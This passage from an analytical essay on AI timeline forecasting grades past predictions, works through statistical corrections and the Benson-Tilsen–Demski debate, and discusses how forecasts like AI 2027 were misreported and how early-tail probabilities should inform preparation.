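Predictions about particular jobs come closer to that. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. The same year, Ford promised to have taxis without steering wheels on the road by 2021. Hospitals still need radiologists, and Ford never launched the taxis, although Waymo now runs driverless ones in several American cities. In both fields, impressive demonstrations came years before AI could do the whole job, which is a reason to expect a delay between AI that does well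 on research benchmarks and AI that doubles the pace of research.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades Hinton's prediction as a miss, along with Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code in 2025 and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. By August 2026, only one of the five forecasts it had settled was correct. The site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, so this is a poor estimate of how often AI forecasts fail. Todd judges company leaders less harshly, with the rule that what they expect in six months has usually taken six to 18 months.

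*AI 2027* was also too fast, but only slightly. The AI Futures Project compared its predictions with events in August 2026 and found that AI was progressing at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's speed, so an event set two years into the scenario would take 27 to 34 months. Todd ranks it among the most accurate forecasts, even though the scenario showed what the group thought most likely, which was faster than its median forecast. The group's biggest miss was on public attention to AI, where it expected concern to grow much more than the survey it used for grading showed.

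### Three ways to correct a forecast

Suppose someone forecasts the arrival of transformative AI with a log-normal curve that has a median of 20 years from the end of 2026 and a spread (σ) of 0.8. The curve gives a 19% chance of arrival by the end of 2036. The forecaster then learns that similar forecasts have been too slow and considers three corrections.

The simplest correction is to move the whole curve five years earlier. This puts 4% of the probability before the end of 2026, but transformative AI had not arrived by then, so the forecaster has to remove that 4% and scale up the rest.

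Another is to multiply every waiting time by the same fraction, c. The chance of arrival within ten years becomes

P(T ≤ 10) = Φ(ln(10/(c · median))/σ)

If AI takes nine months to make the progress that forecasters expected in a year, c is 0.75 and the median wait falls from 20 years to 15.

The third is to keep the median and widen the curve, here by raising σ from 0.8 to 1.1.

| Correction | Median | 80% interval | Chance by the end of 2031 | Chance by the end of 2036 |
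|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2046 | 2034–2082 | 4% | 19% |
| Move five years earlier | 2042 | 2030–2078 | 16% | 33% |
| Cut waiting times by a quarter | 2041 | 2032–2068 | 8% | 31% |
| Widen | 2046 | 2031–2108 | 10% | 26% |

Moving the curve and cutting the waiting times have almost the same effect on the probability of transformative AI within a decade, but moving the curve gives nearly twice the probability for the first five years. Moving the curve suits a single unexpected jump, after which progress returns to the expected pace. Cutting the waiting times suits a forecaster who has misjudged the pace itself, which is the mistake Todd describes. Armstrong and Sotala recommended widening the curve, which makes sense when past forecasts have been unreliable but not consistently too early or too late.

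The scored forecasts don't show how large the correction should be. AI reached the FrontierMath score Todd had forecast for 2030 in about a fifth of the time he had allowed. If the forecaster in the example cut all waiting times by the same proportion, the median would fall to four years and the chance by 2036 would rise to 87%. That is far too large a correction to base on a benchmark whose scores can rise from near zero to near 100% within a couple of years.

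Forecasters can also easily correct the same error twice. Someone who replaces the slow rate of algorithmic progress in Cotra's biological anchors report with the measured rate has already fixed that forecast's main mistake, and shouldn't then shorten the timeline further because the report was too slow. Likewise, Todd now bases his forecasts on the faster trend, so he shouldn't also speed them up because of the misses of early 2025. A general correction is for errors whose cause the forecaster can't find or can't fix directly.

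The direction of the correction depends on whose forecast it is. Someone who held the views in *AI 2027* should lengthen their remaining waiting times by 11% to 43%, because progress has been slower than they expected. Most LEAP panelists should shorten theirs. These corrections bring the two groups' forecasts closer together, but we can't tell from either group's record where the forecasts should converge.

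### Revising before the news arrives

People who follow AI sometimes say that each new model surprises them and that the next one probably will too. If they mean it, they should change their forecast now. A consistent forecaster's present probability equals the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later:

P(now) = Σ P(news) · P(after that news)

Suppose a forecaster gives transformative AI a 20% chance by 2036. They think there is a 70% chance that next year's models will raise their estimate to 30%, and a 30% chance that disappointing models will lower it to 15%. Their estimate today should be the average of the two, which is 0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 15% = 25.5%. If they wait for the news before updating, they will be using an estimate they already expect to be too low.

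Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the average rating LEAP's superforecasters gave AI's impact by 2040 rose from 7.50 to 7.89 on Nate Silver's scale, and the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Anyone on the panel who expects to raise their rating next year should raise it now, but the past rises alone don't show that more will follow.

Median forecasts that move earlier year after year don't prove that forecasters made a mistake. Someone who handled evidence perfectly would also revise toward earlier dates several times in a row if the news kept supporting them. Surveys of researchers and Metaculus forecasts have both moved much earlier since 2022, but forecasters respond to the same events, such as the launch of ChatGPT. Ten forecasts that all moved earlier may therefore reflect only one or two pieces of news, which is a reason to be cautious about extending the trend.

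A consistent forecaster can also expect their median to fall, because consistency only requires that they expect no change, on average, in their probabilities. Suppose someone gives a 45% chance to arrival in 2035 and a 55% chance to arrival in 2075, so their median is 2075. They expect news that is equally likely to raise the chance of 2035 to 55% or lower it to 35%, which average to 45%. A rise would move the median to 2035, while a drop would leave it at 2075. The forecaster should therefore expect the median to fall by 20 years on average, but has no reason to change the probabilities today.

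Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasts show the danger of assuming that a forecaster's dates will keep moving in the same direction. When *AI 2027* came out, his median for AGI was 2028, and by late 2025 it had moved to about 2030. A reader who expected the drift to continue would have chosen still later dates, just before Kokotajlo moved back toward earlier ones in 2026. Good's dates moved 16 years later between 1962 and 1970, but extending that drift would have improved the forecast. Forecasts whose dates have passed are better evidence of a mistake than revisions are, because they can be compared with what happened.

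### Do errors about benchmarks carry over?

An economist could accept that forecasts of AI progress in mathematics and programming were too slow and still see no reason to change a forecast of transformative AI. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that they were right. If people underestimate AI's performance on tests but not its effect on the world, a correction based on tests would make forecasts of that effect less accurate.

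Some older evidence for this comes from *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023), which examined 69 forecasts that had come due. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers. They had also slightly overestimated economic measures, such as the share prices of technology companies, though that could have been chance. The forecasts showed no overall bias in either direction. Prieto doubts that some of these measures are good indicators of AI progress, since the computing questions included supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations. Most of the forecasts also came due before ChatGPT's release or soon after it.

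More recent forecasts of AI's use and revenue have also been too low, so the error isn't limited to tests. The 421 forecasters in Epoch AI's comparison expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to earn $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Todd reports that most LEAP panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by then, but the figure was 5.7%. Still, even revenue of $100 billion a year is only about 0.3% of American GDP.

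The lack of an effect on GDP is weaker evidence for the economist's case than it seems. Todd expected rapid progress and also predicted that most of the economy would carry on as normal for a while, so we can't use the outcome to decide between fast and slow timelines. Transformative AI as Ord defines it also depends on the pace of research, which could double well before output or employment changed much.

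Evidence about research is therefore more relevant than GDP or FrontierMath. The AI Futures Project's model, for example, assigned a low probability to the recent acceleration at Anthropic. That error concerns one company and one field, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that experts disagree about whether AI's gains in reasoning will extend beyond mathematics and programming.

A forecaster who is unsure whether the errors carry over to transformative AI can apply part of the correction. In the worked example, cutting waiting times by a quarter raised the chance of transformative AI by 2036 from 19% to 31%. Someone who thinks the correction is as likely to apply as not should average the two and say 25%.

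The same correction adds much less probability when a forecaster starts with a distant date. With a median of 2070 and the same spread, the chance of transformative AI by the end of 2036 is 3%, and cutting waiting times by a quarter raises it to only 7%. Raising it to 10% would require cutting them by more than a third.

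## Does the argument assume short timelines from the start?

A correction for past errors scales whatever forecast someone began with, so it can't show that the original forecast was reasonable. Critics of short timelines object to that original forecast. They argue that uncertainty alone is as compatible with a 0% chance of transformative AI in the next ten years as with a 25% chance, so anyone who argues from uncertainty and arrives at 30% must have added another belief. They suspect it is the belief that transformative AI is already close.

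### From the same ignorance to a later date

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), a written debate with the AI safety researcher Abram Demski, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen complains that people who expect AGI soon leave out a step in their argument. He had asked many of them to explain their reasoning, mostly without success, so he reconstructed it. In his reconstruction, they see AI succeeding at more and more tasks, may concede that it does badly on truly new ones, and conclude that it will soon manage those too. Benson-Tilsen asks what justifies that conclusion.

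His own argument also starts from ignorance. He argues that general intelligence probably requires several ideas about how minds work, and that a computer doesn't contain those ideas by default, just as a pile of steel isn't a bridge. He sees no strong evidence that researchers already have most of them, so he concludes that nobody knows much about the date and that "an uninformed stance implies smeared out, aka 'long', timelines". A defender of broad timelines could accept all of this except the claim that smeared-out timelines are long.

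Benson-Tilsen had put numbers on this view in 2023, in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*. He gave AGI a 3% to 10% chance in the next 10 to 15 years and 40% to 45% in the 45 years after that, with a median of about 2075. Spreading the probability evenly within each period gives between 2% and 10% for the ten years to the end of 2036. He would have gone lower, but he raised his estimate to allow for the chance that his model was wrong, so even this critic's probability for the early period comes partly from uncertainty. He also defines AGI as AI that affects the world the way humanity did, by working out how to work things out. He accepts that a narrower AI could transform the world without meeting this definition, so his figure for transformative AI should be a little higher.

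Benson-Tilsen was mainly criticizing Demski's forecast of 50% to 60% by 2030. His own forecast was 0.5% to 1%, but he said he wouldn't have found 15% so strange. The charge of assuming short timelines is much weaker against a forecast like Ord's, which gives 20% by about 2031. According to Wiblin (2026), Ord thinks AGI could easily be more than a decade away, which suggests he didn't start by assuming short timelines.

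Demski compared the disagreement to two people watching water rise behind a dam. The level has been growing exponentially and is now several feet high. One person fears that it will soon overflow, while the other insists that the dam is very tall and that it would be a coincidence to be standing there just as it overflowed. Benson-Tilsen replied that the recent rise came from a second dam upstream, which is now fully open. The water behind that dam represented the stock of human writing that companies use to train models, and they can't repeat the gain from exploiting it for the first time. Demski expected another dam to burst. He argued that an AI that could find every published idea about AI, combine them and write the code would greatly speed up research, even if it had no ideas of its own.

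In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky says that the date of AGI depends on the available computing power, how fast people learn about intelligence, and how much computing power AGI takes at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first, and have to use judgement to estimate the other two.

As Demski went through the steps, he lowered his forecast for 2030 to about 30%. He said he would put the probability no higher than 10% if training runs grew 568-fold by mid-2030 and nothing else changed. At least 20 of his 30 percentage points therefore depended on new methods.

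### If AI needs a new idea

In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, part of an earlier exchange with Scott Alexander, Marcus answered "probably so". In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Alexander grants this for the sake of argument and asks how long the shift would take.

He lists six landmarks on the way to today's models:

- neural networks in the 1950s
- networks with several layers in 1967
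- modern deep learning in 2010
- the transformer, the design behind language models, in 2017
- training on human feedback, which led to chatbots, in 2022
- step-by-step reasoning before answering in 2024

AGI would probably share some of this ancestry. LeCun, for example, rejects language models but not deep learning. So Alexander asks how long the field might wait for another advance as big as the transformer or deep learning. He uses Lindy's law, which is essentially Gott's rule for how long a trend will last. The transformer is nine years old, so the median wait is nine years, with a 25% chance of waiting three years or less. Deep learning is sixteen years old, so the median wait is sixteen years, with a 25% chance of waiting five years or less. The rule gives a 53% chance of an advance as big as the transformer within ten years, and a 38% chance of one as big as deep learning.

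A new idea also takes time to spread. ChatGPT appeared five years after the transformer. Alexander thinks companies spent most of that time scaling up, though, and could now give a new idea enough computing power immediately. If the delay were five years again, the idea would have to arrive by the end of 2031, and the chances would drop to 36% and 24%.

Those are high odds for people who consider language models a dead end. But Alexander infers them from a single interval, and his list includes a 43-year gap, from 1967 to 2010. He also assumes that one more idea would be enough, though six landmarks haven't produced AGI and a seventh might not either.

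Benson-Tilsen thinks that several ideas are missing and that many of them have to come in sequence. In his 2023 essay he suggested modelling the wait with Erlang distributions, which describe how long it takes for a given number of events to occur when they arrive at random at a steady average rate. If ideas arrive at a rate of r a year, the chance of at least k of them within t years is

P = 1 − e^(−rt) · [1 + rt + (rt)²/2! + … + (rt)^(k−1)/(k−1)!]

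Alexander's list can be used to estimate how often new ideas arrive. Five advances came in the roughly 70 years after the first one, or one every 14 years. Three have come in the 16 years since deep learning, or about one every five years. The table shows the chance that all the missing ideas arrive in time to matter by the end of 2036.

| Ideas still missing | One every 14 years, no delay | One every 14 years, five-year delay | Pace since 2010, no delay | Pace since 2010, five-year delay |
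|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 30% | 85% | 61% |
| 2 | 16% | 5% | 56% | 24% |
| 3 | 4% | 0.6% | 29% | 7% |
| 4 | 0.6% | Under 0.1% | 12% | 2% |
| 1 to 4, equally likely | 18% | 9% | 45% | 23% |

So the claim that AI needs a new idea is only a weak reason to assign a low probability to transformative AI within a decade. Needing three new ideas would be a strong reason, but few people who say AI needs a new idea have tried to count how many it needs.

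The choice of pace matters almost as much. The faster pace comes from counting human feedback and step-by-step reasoning as advances of the necessary size. Demski leans toward it because AI companies have changed their training methods about every two years, when the old ones stopped delivering improvements. If an attempt fails, they can try another. Benson-Tilsen thinks the missing ideas are the kind that most researchers never have and a lucky one has only once. Demski asked why he excluded existing AI progress from the comparison, since most algorithms improve through many modest changes. Benson-Tilsen replied that if the number of horses pulling a carriage has doubled from one to two to four to eight, it doesn't follow that horses will soon pull a skyscraper. Vehicles did become that powerful, but it took several other technologies.

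AI might also help find the ideas. Benson-Tilsen thinks AI is unlikely to much more than double the speed of the research that matters. But doubling the slower pace in the table would raise the bottom figure with a five-year delay from 9% to 18%.

If scaling stalls, Alexander expects a delay of only a few months. He thinks companies will try the proposals they already have, then continue from where language models stopped. This assumes that one of those proposals is right. *Foom and doom 1* expects a new kind of AI to make a sudden leap, but one reader argues in a reply that a weaker version would come first. The reader adds that developers might combine it with language models, and that it would still take a reasonable amount of time to pass through the human range of ability. A delay of a few years seems more likely than a few months.

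Alexander himself doubts that a new idea is necessary. In *My AI Opinions*, he gives AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs a 25% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2034. He argues that AI is in a sense already smart enough but is held back by confusion, poor awareness of its situation, a tendency to make things up and weakness at acting on its own. Benson-Tilsen's 2023 essay criticises this kind of argument, which he calls "we just need X". He argues that a bridge can fall even if nobody can see what would make it fall. He adds that the first working version of X is rarely the full one. For example, programs have mastered board games by playing against themselves, but the play through which children learn is far richer.

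### Taking a 30% forecast apart

To see how much each assumption contributes, suppose a forecaster calculates the chance of transformative AI by the end of 2036 as

P = [w · a + (1 − w) · b] · c

Here w is the chance that present methods are enough. If they are, a is the chance that they produce AI able to do most research by the end of 2036. If they aren't, b is the chance that new ideas produce it by then. Finally, c is the chance that such AI doubles the pace of research before the decade ends.

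The forecaster sets w at 50% and c at 75%. A log-normal curve with a median wait of eight years and a spread (σ) of 1 gives 59% for a. The table of missing ideas gives 23% for b, based on the pace since 2010 and a five-year delay. Together, these values give 31%. The next table reverses one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Reversed | Chance by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling the pace of research is enough to count | Economic growth must also exceed 5% a year | 15% |
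| Eight years is the median wait with present methods | Eight years is the single likeliest wait | 17% |
| New ideas arrive at the pace since 2010 | They arrive at the pace since the 1950s | 25% |
| Present methods have a 50% chance of being enough | They have no chance | 17% |
| Able AI has a 75% chance of doubling the pace of research in time | It has a 25% chance | 10% |
| All five | All five reversed | 1% |

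Reversing any one assumption, including the belief that present methods might work, leaves the forecast at 10% or higher, but reversing two takes it below 10% for seven of the ten possible pairs. The critics are therefore right that uncertainty alone doesn't produce the 30%, though they would be wrong to say that it all comes from one belief about AI being close.

The choice of threshold misleads only when someone quotes the probability of meeting an easy threshold as if it were the probability of meeting a hard one. These probabilities can differ a lot. Erdil's median for automating remote work was 2045, but *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives his median for American economic growth above 5% a year as 2055 to 2060. With the wider of the two spreads applied earlier to sceptics' dates, the later median lowers his implied chance by 2036 from 28% to between 13% and 17%. The first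 reversal in the table therefore halves c. Matthew Barnett, the other guest, put the same growth at 2035 to 2040, so someone can use a strict threshold and still give a probability of at least 10%.

The centre is easier to overlook because someone who says "about eight years" may mean either the median or the most likely date, and here the difference nearly halves the forecast.

The step from what AI can do in tests to what it will change has the weakest support. Benson-Tilsen argues that people learned from language models that AI had become surprisingly general, but should also have learned that many tasks need less general intelligence than everyone thought. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that AGI is near, and that AI is ten times as likely to pass graduate exams if AGI is near than if it isn't. When AI passes them, the estimate rises to 53%. If AI can pass mostly by learning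 from text, so that passing is only twice as likely when AGI is near, the estimate should rise to just 18%.

Benson-Tilsen's argument has become harder to apply to mathematics. He predicted that language models probably wouldn't do insightful science on their own in the next few years, or come up with many concepts that mathematicians find interesting. AI has since solved famous open problems, so it can do more than repeat what people wrote. But proving a theorem that someone else stated is different from inventing a concept, so his second prediction may still hold. METR's evidence that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic bears on this step more directly than any exam, though it covers only one company.

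### What a low default assumes

Some critics would reject the whole calculation and start with a chance far below 1% for any given decade, as fergusq did in the exchange with Chappell. But giving the coming decade the same chance as the 1960s also requires an assumption, that the two decades are alike in whatever matters for inventing AGI.

The next ten years clearly differ from earlier decades in some respects. If AI research keeps growing by 11% a year, the rate Davidson used, the next ten years will contain almost twice as much of it as all the years since 1956 combined. The researcher Carl Shulman makes a similar point about computing power, using the same reasoning as the crossing model.

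In a 2023 essay, Benson-Tilsen accepts that reasoning only if every necessary input is growing, and he thinks the supply of people who think deeply about the nature of intelligence, which AGI needs, hardly is. He argues that most new researchers scale up or adjust existing ideas, that many of them think alike, and that adding people does little to speed up discoveries that have to come one after another. He may be right, but this is a substantial claim about how science works. If a fixed share of researchers worked on fundamental questions, their number would grow by 11% a year too. The default stays low only if that share is shrinking or the additional people are of little use.

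The low forecast also stays low when any one of its assumptions is changed. If we start from the 1% in the last row of the table and restore any one of the original assumptions, the result is at most 4%. People who start with high and low forecasts can therefore each concede a point and still disagree widely, which may be why these debates change so few minds.

### Always thirty years away

People who have no argument for where to centre their forecast may be choosing the centre out of habit. Yudkowsky's dialogue cites Platt's law, named after the writer Charles Platt, which holds that any forecast will put human-level AI thirty years after the date of the forecast. Yudkowsky uses it against Cotra's 2020 report, whose elaborate calculation gave a date of about 2050.

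The law fits the older forecasts loosely. Moravec's dates were 22 and 41 years ahead, Kurzweil's and Legg's were a little under 30, and the most-cited researchers' were about 36. The law fits forecasts made since 2022 badly. The median in Grace's 2023 survey was 24 years away, Ord's is 12, and the Metaculus median in mid-2025 was eight.

A habit of predicting transformative AI in thirty years would put a sizeable probability on the next ten years, whatever the decade. With the spreads used for the sceptics' dates, a median of thirty years implies an 8% to 16% chance within ten. Someone who had repeated that forecast every ten years since 1956 would have given those odds seven times. Even if the odds were right each time, seven failures in a row would have had a 30% to 54% chance, so the record doesn't refute them. But it doesn't support them either, and a 10% that comes from habit isn't evidence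 about the 2030s.

One way to check whether a forecast date rests on its stated reason or on habit is to change the reason and see whether the date moves. In Cotra's type of model it does, as the median moved by more than eight years when Crox put in measured growth rates. Most of the people Muehlhauser questioned in 2015 hardly changed their dates after he changed their minds about their reasons, suggesting that those dates came from habit.

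Benson-Tilsen has noticed that people who expect AGI soon give a wide variety of reasons. This may be because many good arguments support the same conclusion, but he also considers that these people may share a belief he hasn't identified, that he talks to an unusual group, or that they hold the conclusion for some other reason and justify it afterwards. Demski acknowledges the last possibility in his own case. His median estimate for superintelligence is decades away after he talks to Benson-Tilsen, and less than ten years away after he talks to Kokotajlo.

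Practical priorities can also bias people toward short timelines. In a reply to Ord's Forethought essay, one reader largely agrees that forecasts should be broad but thinks most people should still concentrate on short timelines, because early arrival would be more dangerous and a world that still resembles the present one is easier to plan for. These are reasons to prepare for early arrival, but they don't affect how likely it is. Still, people who work every day on scenarios for 2029 can easily come to think 2029 is more probable than their evidence warrants.

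## Typical date or early tail: what people disagree about

Two people can hold the same forecast and still sound as if they disagree, because a broad forecast has several accurate summaries. For example, in early 2026 Kokotajlo forecast when AI would at least match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His forecast peaks in 2028 and has its median in 2030, with a 28% chance of arrival during the current American presidential term. Based on that same 28%, an official could warn a minister that such AI might well arrive before the next president takes office, and a colleague could object that it probably won't.

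Ord, writing for Forethought, thinks a substantial amount of the disagreement over timelines arises because some people focus on early dates and others on more typical ones. AI enthusiasts and people worried about human extinction both talk about the next few years, because arrival then would matter so much. More cautious people reply that 10 or 20 years is more likely. Ord's own forecast is consistent with both views, but neither is enough to plan with. In Kokotajlo's forecast, the next presidential term is the most likely one for arrival, yet someone who prepared only for that term would have a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong period.

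### How AI 2027 became a date

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described the arrival of superhuman AI as a story with specific dates. They called it both their best guess and one of many possible futures. Almost a million people visited the website within weeks, and many took the title as a prediction.

AI 2027 is named for the single year its authors thought most likely for AGI. When they began drafting in January 2024, 2027 was also Kokotajlo's median, but Lifland's was 2038. By publication in April 2025, their medians were 2028 and 2031, so neither thought AGI more likely than not by the end of 2027. In November 2025, they added a note to the introduction explaining this.

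The note didn't prevent a second misunderstanding. After the group released a new model at the end of 2025, several newspapers reported that its forecast had slipped. *The Guardian* ran the story under a headline about an expert delaying the possible destruction of humanity. The AI Futures Project listed the errors in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). Some articles implied that the group had been confident about 2027, some compared the old mode with a new median, and some credited Kokotajlo with a forecast that used Lifland's numbers. Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030, and the mode by about one, from 2027 to 2028. Comparing the old mode with the new median makes the change look like three or four years.

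The group wrote to the publications, and the only one that replied denied any error. But the group admits that it hadn't displayed its old medians or new mode prominently, and people were always likely to overlook the uncertainty in a scenario with a year in its title. Ord remarks that most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened, and he expects some of these complaints in 2027. Yet in early 2026 Kokotajlo gave at least a 73% chance that AI of this kind would not exist by the end of 2027.

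Even Lifland and colleagues had not always meant the same thing by a date. Their published materials implied that they allowed for government action and other non-technical delays, but some of them were assuming there would be none. In August 2026, they settled on forecasting what happens if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible.

### Should the headline be the 10% year?

If readers will remember only one date, it could be one earlier than the median. Colbourn (2022), in *AGI x-risk timelines*, proposed that forecasters lead with the year by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving, and treat it as the deadline for making AI safe. Waiting until the median date would mean accepting a 50% chance of being too late. Colbourn also proposed treating a 10% chance within ten years as "crunch time", and suggested that a consensus on that figure was forming.

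Stefan Schubert, a commenter, disputed the consensus. Colbourn's main evidence for it was Karnofsky's estimate of more than 10% by 2036, which was 14 years away. Colbourn conceded that this meant only 6% or 7% within ten years, but said the lower figure wouldn't change much about what to do. That is reasonable, but it suggests that 10% is not a special threshold.

Another objection is that early warnings are usually false alarms. Even if a forecaster's probabilities are accurate, nine out of ten of their 10% dates will pass without the event. In January 2026, Colbourn (2026) announced in *AI Risk timelines* that the 10% year was 2026, and by early December AGI had not arrived. This doesn't show that the 10% was wrong, but a public that has heard several such warnings may stop listening. A commenter made the same point in 2018 about loudly advertising a significant chance of AGI within ten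 years. The reply was that public relations are a separate question from what the best estimate is. They are, but Colbourn's proposal is about which part of the estimate to publicise, so the effect on the public is relevant.

Forecasters are also least able to check the early tail of their forecasts. If a log-normal forecast has a median of 2046, its 10% date is 2037, 2034 or 2031 for a spread (σ) of 0.5, 0.8 or 1.1 respectively, and few people have good reasons for their choice of spread. Early probabilities can also change quickly. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at that AI safety group, raised his estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. He described these guesses as "pretty reflectively unstable", meaning they shift when he thinks about them again.

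Medians are not much steadier. Lifland's median for AGI or transformative AI went from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025, then back to 2035 by the end of that year. Between 2021 and July 2022, his median moved ten years earlier, while his probability for 2036 roughly doubled, from a little over 10% to about 20%. It is better to publish several numbers than one, as Scott Alexander does in *My AI Opinions*. He gives a 25% date of 2027, a median of 2034 and a 75% date of 2045, and names 2031 as the most likely scenario.

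Anyone who quotes an early date also has to say which event it refers to. Colbourn took the 10% from a combination of forecasting sites. The commenter fergusq pointed out that one of the underlying Metaculus questions counts an AI as "weakly general" if it passes a version of the Turing test, a language test and a school mathematics exam, and learns an old video game. Colbourn answered that a single system able to do all four would have to be fairly general. Fergusq thought a company could train one model on those tasks without making it good at anything else, so people worried about AI improving itself should forecast automated AI research directly. An easy threshold brings the 10% date forward, so people can easily end up using the early tail for one event to warn about another.

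### When the tail should decide

Suppose that preparing for early arrival costs 1 and has a probability p of averting a loss L. Preparation is worth its cost if

p · L > 1, or L > 1/p

At a probability of 1%, preparing has a positive expected gain only if the loss it would prevent is more than 100 times the cost of preparing. At 10% the loss must be more than 10 times the cost, and at 30% more than 3.3 times. The table shows the expected gain from preparing, p · L − 1, where p is the probability and both the gain and the loss L are measured in multiples of the cost.

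| Loss averted (L) | p = 1% | p = 10% | p = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.95 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 50 | −0.5 | +4 | +14 |
| 500 | +4 | +49 | +149 |

If being unprepared would cause a loss 500 times the cost of preparing, people who put the probability of transformative AI within a decade at 1% and at 30% should both prepare, even though they disagree about dates. If the loss would be only 50 times the cost, people at 10% and 30% should still prepare, but someone at 1% should not.

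Baumann's *Thoughts on short timelines* (2018) put the chance of AGI within ten years at 1–2% and rejected 10%, and its readers disagreed about whether the difference mattered. One asked what anyone would do differently, and thought the choice between the two estimates was rather meaningless unless people would ignore a 1% chance of an asteroid hitting Earth but go all out to prevent a 10% chance. Another replied that the size of the probability obviously matters between 0.01% and 90%, and that nothing makes 1% and 10% an exception. This reader added that money spent on AI can't be spent on other dangers, so someone who gives AI 1% and a catastrophic pandemic 10% should have different priorities from someone who gives them the reverse. The first reader still wanted to know which plans would differ, and knew of no public plan for AGI within ten years at either probability.

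The arithmetic supports the first reader on whether to prepare at all, when the stakes are very high, and the second on how much to spend. If each doubling of the budget averts the same additional loss, the best budget is proportional to the probability, so an increase from 1% to 10% justifies spending ten times as much. In 2022 Colbourn wanted 100 to 1,000 times the existing resources, which that increase would not justify by itself unless the existing budget was already much too small.

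The p in the formula is lower than the chance of early arrival, because preparation may be unnecessary or may fail. If AI has a 20% chance of arriving early and preparation would prevent the loss in a quarter of those cases, p is 5%, and preparation is worthwhile only if the loss is more than 20 times the cost of preparing.

The early tail should drive decisions when the possible loss is large compared with the cost of preparing and preparation has to begin before anyone knows the date. Ord thinks AI meets the second condition, because the uncertainty will probably last until the events are under way, when only the bluntest responses will be possible. The median is the right number for someone offered an even bet on whether AI will arrive by a certain year. Many other decisions depend on the chance that AI arrives within a particular period, such as the five years a book might take to have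 any influence. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value.

### Early hedges and slow projects

Ord wants governments, universities and civil society to give early arrival more weight than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for it. He thinks people who already work on AI safety do this, and may be betting on early arrival rather than just hedging against it.

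A bet of that kind leaves out later scenarios, which today's plans may not fit. By 2035 the United States will have had at least one new president, and different companies may lead in AI. China may have built a strong chip industry in response to export controls. Later arrival also leaves time for projects that mature slowly, such as founding a research field, building an organisation or training students. In 2009, for example, Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill started Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income to charity. It now has more than 10,000 members, and Ord credits it with thousands of times the impact he would have had alone.

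In an interview with Rob Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord accepts that the risk of being overtaken by AI might cut the expected value of a five-year project by a fifth or even a half. The project is still worth choosing if it would otherwise achieve ten times as much as a quick one. Ord suspects that people avoid slow projects partly because they imagine how foolish they would feel if AI made years of work obsolete, but feeling foolish later wouldn't make the original choice wrong. People also don't each have to hedge, because some can work on the next two years and others on the 2040s, as long as somebody covers each period.

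Ryan Greenblatt responded to Ord's essay by urging most people to concentrate on short timelines. Greenblatt expects early arrival to be more dangerous and easier to plan for, and also thinks that work aimed at early scenarios usually remains useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at late scenarios helps less if AI comes early. Another commenter doubted that focusing on early arrival does so little harm, because AI companies use "this could be coming soon" to justify building powerful systems first. Greenblatt's biggest concession is that slow work may matter more for people trying to improve the long-run future than for those trying to prevent a disaster.

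People disagree partly about the forecast. Greenblatt gives full automation of AI research about a 50% chance within five years, while Ord gives transformative AI about 20%. These are different events, and automated research may come first, so their forecasts are probably closer than they look. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) separates the probability of a scenario from its leverage, meaning how much good a given effort would do if that scenario came about. If early arrival has a 20% chance, effort has to do more than four times as much good in the early scenario to be better spent there, but at 50% it only has to do slightly more.

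Some plans don't depend on when AGI arrives. Elmore (2025), in *Enough about AI timelines*, argues that most changes in forecasts are irrelevant to anyone with a robust plan, and that a plan that every small update upsets is probably too fragile. Elmore leads PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause on developing the most advanced models. That aim makes sense whether AGI is three years away or fifteen, but the difference matters to someone deciding whether to start a doctorate.

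### When the curves themselves disagree

Asking two people for the probability of the same event in the same periods can show whether they really disagree or only frame their forecasts differently. The overlap between their forecasts is the sum of the smaller probability from each period.

| Period | Kokotajlo, early 2026 | Ord, interpolated | A sceptical commenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| To January 2029 | 28% | 10% | About 0% |
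| To January 2033 | 35% | 18% | About 0% |
| To January 2037 | 13% | 16% | About 0% |
| Later or never | 24% | 56% | About 100% |
| **Overlap with Kokotajlo** | – | **65%** | **24%** |

The forecasts are not for identical events, and the overlaps are upper limits because the last period is so long. Still, Kokotajlo and Ord distribute most of their probability the same way, even though Kokotajlo is famous for short timelines and Ord argues against having them.

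A commenter replying to *AI Risk timelines* (2026) put the chance of AGI by the end of 2035 at "much less than 1 in 10,000", while Kokotajlo's forecast implies well over 50%. They would still disagree if both talked only about the median or only about the tail. Evidence would have to multiply the commenter's odds by more than 1,100 to raise that probability to 10%. The commenter disputes the evidence itself, partly because they believe that most AI experts disagree with people who expect AGI soon, and that the model behind *AI 2027* mostly returned its authors' own guesses.

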